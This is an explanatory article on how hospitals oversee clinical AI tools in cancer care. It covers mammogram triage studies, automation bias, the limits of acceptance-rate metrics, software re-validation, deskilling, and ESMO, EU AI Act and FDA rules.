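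Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result may also reduce legal risk. In one study, mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Bernstein, who co-wrote the study, told AJMC (2026) that practices have to weigh longer reading times against lower liability.

For mammograms and other images that take seconds to read, recording an opinion before seeing the AI's result is probably worth the time, with alerts only for strong disagreements. For contours, this would cancel most of the time saved, because the oncologist would have to draw the outline herself. A department could ask for hand-drawn outlines in a small random sample of cases and use the AI's draft for the rest.

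Recording a first opinion before seeing the AI's result can become a formality. A radiologist who enters "normal" within two seconds of opening every mammogram is waiting for the AI. If she never changes an answer after an alert, the service is paying for advice that has no effect.

### Which cases the AI handles alone

The service also has to decide whether a doctor must see every case. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review from January 2026, describes three ways to add AI to a programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI can act as one of the two readers, sort the mammograms beforehand, or show its marks to both radiologists. Sorting can save the most work if nobody reads the mammograms that the AI classifies as safe.

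| Where | Type of evidence | Mammograms no radiologist reads | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Simulation on mammograms from 2003 to 2018 | 38% | 6.6 per 1,000, against 6.7 | 23.6 per 1,000, against 23.9 |
| Germany | Calculation from screening in 2021 to 2023 | 57% | 17% more than without AI | 15% fewer than without AI |
| Spain | Prospective study of women screened in 2022 to 2024 | About two-thirds | 7.3 per 1,000, against 6.3 | 55 per 1,000, against 48 |

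The Dutch study was a simulation, not a trial. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), Verboom and colleagues used half of 41,469 old mammograms to set the thresholds and the other half to test the strategy. The AI estimated the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. If its uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman; otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

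The measure of uncertainty was entropy, which is highest when a probability is near 50% and lowest when it is near 0% or 100%. The software ranked mammograms better when its uncertainty was low, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.87 when it was high, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Among the low-uncertainty mammograms, it would have cleared only one woman whose cancer the radiologists had found.

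The simulation couldn't show what would happen to women whom only the AI would have recalled, because nobody had sent them for further tests. It also couldn't show how radiologists would cope once the AI had removed the clear cases from their list. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms the AI was uncertain about. They would therefore spend their days on the cases they find hardest. Her team is planning a prospective study.

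The AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, and Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. A service could partly address that concern by having a radiologist check every AI-only recall. At 23.6 recalls per 1,000 women, this would add only four or five readings per 1,000.

The Spanish study is stronger evidence because it followed women through screening. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the software cleared the low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Detection rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, and recalls rose by about seven per 1,000. The extra cancers must have been found through the AI support, since leaving mammograms unread can't detect any. In women screened with tomosynthesis, a kind of three-dimensional mammography, detection and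 recall stayed about the same.

A service can choose how much of this risk to take. In 2019, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* tested different cut-offs on a 10-point score. Leaving out mammograms that scored 5 or less reduced the reading workload by 47% but excluded 7% of the cancers. A cut-off of 2 reduced the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of the cancers. In a programme with 60 cancers among 10,000 women, a cut-off of 5 would exclude about four cancers and a cut-off of 2 fewer than one, though radiologists would have missed some of these anyway. Current software is better, but each service still has to choose a cut-off using its own figures.

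Checking the cleared mammograms afterwards is hard because so few contain cancer. In the German control group, radiologists who couldn't see the AI's tags found one cancer in about 4,300 mammograms that the AI had classified as normal. An audit of 500 cleared mammograms would probably find none, even if the AI missed twice as many cancers as expected. The service should instead count interval cancers among the women the AI cleared, and regularly run known cancers through the software. A sudden change in the share of mammograms it clears would give an earlier warning of a problem.

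None of this supports letting AI choose treatments alone, because a tumour board may never learn that another drug would have worked better.

### What the screen shows and asks

A service can reduce false alarms without changing the threshold by using the tool only where the disease is more common. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement from five radiology societies, gives the example of software that finds collapsed lungs. The software raises fewer false alarms if the hospital runs it only on inpatients, but then other patients don't benefit from it.

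Showing the AI's uncertainty is not always an effective safeguard. In one melanoma study, clinicians trusted predictions labelled "uncertain" as much as those labelled "certain". The traffic lights in Qazi and colleagues' second trial worked better, perhaps because they came from other models and stood out more. Verboom warns that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a stated probability is a poor guide to how certain the software should be. So far, using uncertainty to decide which cases people read has shown more promise than displaying it beside the answer.

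Designers can also require doctors to take a step before accepting the AI's advice, such as requesting it, waiting for it, or writing down why it might be wrong. They call these steps cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an experiment in which making people consider why the AI might be wrong significantly reduced over-reliance, compared with ordinary explanations. People often found the most effective steps the most frustrating.

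Fogliato and colleagues point out that most participants in this research were not doctors, and that experts may react differently. *Who Does What?* cites studies in which forcing steps made automation bias worse, and mentions physicians who stop paying attention to alerts. Among the trials with medical professionals described here, Fogliato and colleagues' provides the clearest evidence that committing to an answer first reduces agreement with wrong advice, but its cases were dogs, not human patients. No trial described here tested whether making oncologists justify their decisions reduces how often they accept wrong advice.

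A service that wants to try asking doctors for written reasons should do so sparingly, such as when the AI's advice would change the treatment. It should ask for a reason whether the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, because if only rejections require one, accepting is the quickest way to finish the case. When most of the reasons read "clinical judgement", doctors have stopped thinking about the question, and the service should remove it or ask it less often.

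### Why a 95% acceptance rate proves little

Software can easily count how often doctors accept its advice, so vendors and managers tend to report that figure. In the table below, three imaginary departments each receive 1,000 recommendations and accept 950.

| Department | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
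| B | 902 | 48 | 48 | 2 |
| C | 800 | 0 | 150 | 50 |

Departments A, B and C all accept 95% of the AI recommendations they receive. Department A accepts all the correct advice and rejects all the wrong advice. Department B accepts 96% of the wrong advice and rejects some of the correct advice. Department C has much worse software and accepts three-quarters of its wrong advice.

The rate doesn't measure trust either. A doctor may accept a contour she dislikes because she has no time to redraw it, or follow a flag because she is afraid of being sued.

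To tell these departments apart, a service needs to record the doctor's first opinion if there was one, the AI's output and software version, the final decision, and what the patient turned out to have. What the patient had is hardest to establish when the doctor rejected the AI's advice. The German radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and the women involved usually had no further tests. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, but the service will find out only if it checks what happened to the women by their next screening.

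### Rechecking the software and the people

Brady and colleagues recommend re-evaluating every AI model at least once a year, and considering a re-evaluation whenever the manufacturer issues a new version. They also advise counting the cases that the software failed to process and recording which scanner produced each image, because a fault may affect only one machine.

When the true answer isn't available, one suggestion is to compare the AI's output with the radiologist's final report. This is easy to do, but agreement is weak evidence that the AI is right if the radiologist saw its output before writing the report. An opinion the radiologist recorded before seeing the output is a better comparison.

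Another reason to recheck software after an update is that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software might overlook a change in its performance. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, gives this warning in an editorial quoted by Hall. She recommends regularly testing the software on a separate set of images that represents the hospital's own patients.

The department should run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and review every answer that changed. Suppose each version finds 170 of 200 cancers, but the new one misses ten that the old one found. The total is the same, but radiologists who have learned where the old version tends to fail will be checking for the wrong errors. The vendor should not have access to the stored cases, because it could train the software on them.

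To check whether radiologists catch the AI's errors, a department can insert old cases in which the AI was wrong into the ordinary reading list. As with the planted-error test, each radiologist reads too few of these cases to be judged individually, but the department can pool the results to judge whether the workflow is safe. Suppose eight radiologists each see about one such case a week for a year and accept the AI's error in 160 of 400. The true rate is then probably between 35% and 45%, or in a somewhat wider range because radiologists differ. The system must remove each inserted case before anyone sends a letter to a patient.

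People who worry about deskilling often favor AI-off sessions, but no study described here has tested whether these sessions preserve skill. In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection fell even though clinicians did about half of the examinations without AI. If AI caused that fall, the study gives some reason to doubt that AI-off sessions are enough to prevent skill loss.

Sessions using stored cases with known answers are more promising, because doctors find out what they missed and the department can measure their skill without withholding AI from patients. If ten oncologists each spend two hours a quarter on them, the sessions take 80 hours a year in total. They are failing if the department cancels them whenever it is busy, or if it has no plan for responding to a falling score.

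### Deciding which skills to keep

A service can't test every skill, so it has to choose which ones to test. For each task, it should ask what would happen to patients if the software failed tomorrow, and who would catch its errors while it is running.

| Task | If the software fails | Who must catch its errors | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding polyps during colonoscopy | The examination continues without it | The endoscopist, during the examination | Every endoscopist keeps the skill |
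| Outlining the heart before radiotherapy | Planning slows down or stops | The oncologist who approves the outline | Everyone can still judge where the heart ends, and enough staff can draw it quickly |
| Finding the trials relevant to a treatment choice | The meeting waits, or someone searches by hand | The tumour board | Memory for trial results may fade, but the ability to judge whether a trial fits the patient must not |

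In contouring, an oncologist needs to know where the heart ends to approve an outline, but she needs to draw one quickly only when the software is unavailable. A few people who practise regularly could cover a short failure, but if a vendor withdrew from the market, as happened with Mirada, the department would need to have another tool ready.

In *Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens* (Christensen, 2026), Christine Nellemann, who chairs the Danish Council on Ethics, argues that doctors should keep a broad range of skills and know their field thoroughly so that they can take over when the technology fails. She compares AI with calculators and mobile phones, which made people worse at mental arithmetic and remembering phone numbers. The comparison also supports letting some skills go, since most people have lost very little by forgetting phone numbers.

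Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Lenharo, hopes that awareness of deskilling will lead people to consider which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource. Chehade's story about open surgery shows that a skill that seems essential can become less important as technology improves. Training time is also limited, so trainees who spend an hour contouring by hand have less time to learn how to talk to a dying patient or manage the side effects of a new drug.

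Preserving doctors' ability to overrule the AI may not help patients much if doctors reject good advice about as often as they catch bad advice. That could well become true of some tasks, since LLMs sometimes outscore the doctors who use them. But a service should let a skill lapse only after it has measured how often doctors correct the AI for the better and tested the backup it intends to use instead. For most tasks in cancer care, nobody has published those figures.

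UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an argument by the physicians Parsons and Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but think doctors must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment decision and answer for the outcome. An oncologist who can no longer judge the AI's advice could accept that responsibility in name, but she would have little control over the outcome.

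### Rules and guidance

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) has published guidance on LLMs. Wong, Verlingue and colleagues (2025), in *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, describe how 20 experts reviewed the literature and agreed statements for three types of use:

- Type 1 covers tools for patients, which should complement professional advice and form part of supervised care.
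- Type 2 covers tools for health professionals, such as treatment advice.
- Type 3 covers systems that run in the background, for example to extract data from records.

Types 2 and 3 require systematic validation, transparency and continuous monitoring. ESMO warns against unsupervised or unvalidated use of any type. Co-author Miriam Koopman adds in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* that gaps in a patient's record can cause an LLM to invent clinical details. The guidance is professional advice without legal force.

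The EU's AI Act is legally binding, but its main duties for medical software don't apply yet. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to either 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

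A hospital could satisfy the wording on automation bias with a training course and still have a serious problem, since planted errors misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. Inserting test cases would give the hospital much better evidence of whether its oversight works.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* in January 2026. The underlying law exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

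1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge, such as guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that marks mammograms or drafts contours from scans fails the first condition, so the FDA regulates it. An LLM that recommends treatment from written notes may meet all four. Under the revised guidance, the FDA also does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. So a department can't assume that the FDA has reviewed a treatment-advice tool. The fourth condition also depends on doctors being able to spot errors once they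 see the reasoning, and the experiments on explanations did not show that they can.

### What hospitals reported in autumn 2026

US hospitals have begun to add safeguards. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that, before launching a tool, Parkview Health and other systems now design a way to switch it off. Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). In late October, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) described hospitals adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment.

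Brady and colleagues say that a hospital with an off switch should also decide in advance who hears about a fault, what they do, and how the department works while someone investigates. Eric Poon of Duke Health told Tanner that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". A department can test how well it works without a tool by switching it off for a planned morning, with extra staff on hand, and timing each case.
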